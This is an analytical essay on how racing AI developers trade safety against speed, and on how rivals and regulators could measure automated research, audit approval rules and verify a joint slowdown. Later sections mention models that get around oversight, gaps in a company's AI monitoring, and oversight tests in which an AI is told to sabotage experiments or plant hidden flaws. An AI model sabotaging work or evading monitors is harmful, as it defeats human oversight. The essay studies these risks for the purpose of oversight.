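*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

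If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each weighs a small cut in safety, ε, as follows. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when:

s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

If both teams know everything, the more capable one wins, and its safety depends on its margin, Δ. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of:

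s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. With a margin of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 because it can see that its rival is close, and the risk is 80%.

In the case between these two, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

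| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. According to the paper's summary, danger increases the more teams know, but in the third row, teams that know each other's capabilities run less risk than teams that know only their own. This happens when enmity is low and μ is small, so that cutting corners can easily outweigh a difference in skill.

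Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, which concerns two states, the chance that the first wins is:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is about 2.718, k is each state's capability minus its safety, and m sets how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 in k wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

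Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On average, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Better information would have reduced the pressure in their historical example, the Manhattan Project, which favoured speed over safety partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

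Hostility between rivals also affects the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

The recent history of AI development looks like a race with low decisiveness, since no developer has turned an early lead into a lasting one. That favours openness about capabilities, but this result averages over cases where rivals turn out to be close and cases where they turn out to be far apart. The leading AI developers already know from public benchmarks that they are close, and more precise information could push them towards the dangerous outcome. The race would also become more decisive if leads began to compound.

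In both models, every cut in safety makes a team faster. This is only partly true of human review, because some reviews save more time than they take. A developer would keep those reviews no matter how close its rival was, so the models apply only to reviews that slow the developer down overall.

What developers disclose matters for the same reason. In the first game, a rival has less reason to loosen its review if a developer shows that people approve every large experiment, and more reason if the developer shows that it is two weeks from overtaking the rival.

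### Proposals for measuring automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and how well people oversee it. Six of them bear most directly on a developer's pace or its approval rules:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of actions agents may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rule |
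| Division of compute among research activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define the activities differently |
| Defects in agents' work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Review and later testing may not catch every defect |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | It also rises with larger training runs |
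| Yearly reduction in compute for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It doesn't show what caused the gain |

The first and third measures would be the most informative about human gating, but companies have good reasons not to publish either. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals protect a company's figure only if enough others contribute. If only two developers contributed, each could find its rival's figure by subtracting its own from the total. With five, each could find only the sum of the other four.

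They also warn that most of their measures lag behind events and may miss the most important one. If agents did everything except choose the research direction, the measures would already show very high automation, though progress might not be much faster. If agents then learned to choose the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed.

Cunningham and colleagues want data for a different purpose, to estimate how strongly better models speed up research. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and agents, and how many technical advances come from AI. They also ask companies to report researcher and engineer numbers separately, and to publish total research spending along with a price index for its inputs.

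One of these numbers would reveal a surprising amount. If a developer spends its money where it gets the most research for it, then:

effect of one ECI point on research = γ × share of research spending that goes to running agents

Here γ is the benefit of better models relative to the benefit of running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. If agents account for 10% of a developer's research spending, each extra point makes its research about 1.5% to 3% more productive. If they account for 50%, the gain is 7.5% to 15%, and the top of that range reaches Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimates of γ are out of date, but the example shows why a developer might want to keep its spending on agents secret and why its rivals would want to know it.

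OpenAI wants the law to require public tracking of progress towards self-improving AI, and promises to keep publishing even without such a law. But it also intends to protect security and proprietary information, so it can withhold the figures that rivals would find most useful.

Tracking also has no consequences unless someone decides which results should lead to action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of its published measures that would trigger limits. Their safety policies do contain thresholds for models. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, while OpenAI's "High" level is a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A developer could cross one of these thresholds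 without crossing the other, so a rival can't use them to compare the two companies.

### What the law requires for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large frontier developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also regularly send summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

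New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly when a company puts a model on the EU market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Laws that refer to "deploying" a model may also cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that most of their definitions could extend beyond public or commercial release. Some explicitly included internal use.

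Rivals would learn little about a developer's pace even from the disclosures California requires. These concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could describe its controls in full without revealing how many agents it runs, how long they wait for approval or how much more efficient its training has become. The developer sends summaries of its assessments to a state office, not to competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

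In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could compare written approval rules with what agents do, which is impossible from published figures.

For its October assessment of Anthropic, which it began before the pledge, METR had enough access to judge the company's pace for itself, but Anthropic's redactions keep rivals from checking that judgement. Evaluators who rely on a company's monitoring records can also miss things, because the monitoring itself may have gaps. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness of this kind in OpenAI's monitoring.

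A verdict from evaluators a rival trusts may be enough, even if the rival can't see the evidence. Suppose the rival starts with an even chance that a developer has loosened its review. If evaluators approve 95% of careful developers and 20% of loose ones, their approval lowers that chance to 17%, and close review becomes the rival's better choice in the first game. If they approve 60% of loose developers, the chance falls only to 39%, still above the one-third threshold for switching to close review. With these numbers, evaluators have to catch slightly more than half of loose developers for their approval to change what the rival does.

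How much rivals can trust evaluators' approval of a company depends on how independent the evaluators are. A company that can choose its evaluators, limit what they see or end their access will find it easier to get approval, and its rivals will know this.

### Verifying a slowdown

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

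Anthropic considers a pause in AI development much harder to verify than limits on weapons. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and electricity used for training have many other purposes. A company that secretly continued might also take the lead. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that rivals can verify an agreement, but Anthropic says such verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

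The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because a promise to pause once others verifiably do requires nothing of the company until someone builds a way to verify a pause. In the second game, though, a developer that reviews closely while its rival loosens its review gets only 1, so a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first.

OpenAI's experience in August shows how little an outsider could tell from a company's total chip use. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, most of the chips moved to other models, and total chip use in the affected training work fell by only about 2%. Someone measuring the data centre's electricity use would probably not have noticed. OpenAI concludes that talks about slowing AI should also cover what companies may do with the chips a restriction frees.

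An inspector would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest a program that labels each job sent to a computing cluster as pre-training, experiment, agent use or something else. But labels precise enough to expose a hidden training run might also expose a company's research plans. To protect those plans, the inspector could tell rivals only whether the company had kept to the agreement, but the rivals would then have to trust the inspector and the labelling program.

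Inspection also creates security risks. A detailed list of agents' permissions would show an attacker which systems an agent can change without approval, and each outside inspector is another person whose account an attacker could steal. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit inspection, which they could also use as an excuse to hide that they have loosened a rule.

Companies could also game whatever the inspectors measured. If an agreement required human approval for experiments above 1,000 chip-hours, a developer could split a large experiment into many of 900. If it required approval for every experiment, a tired reviewer could approve each one in three seconds. A minimum reading time would not fix this, because the reviewer could wait without reading.

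Tests that use planted faults are harder to game. Chan and colleagues propose oversight tests in which an organisation instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, then counts how many the normal checks catch. If an outside inspector planted 50 faults and reviewers caught 45, the catch rate would be 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The company could publish that figure without revealing its methods or its pace. However, the tests would have to run in an isolated copy of the research environment to prevent real damage, and reviewers who recognised the copy might read more carefully than usual.
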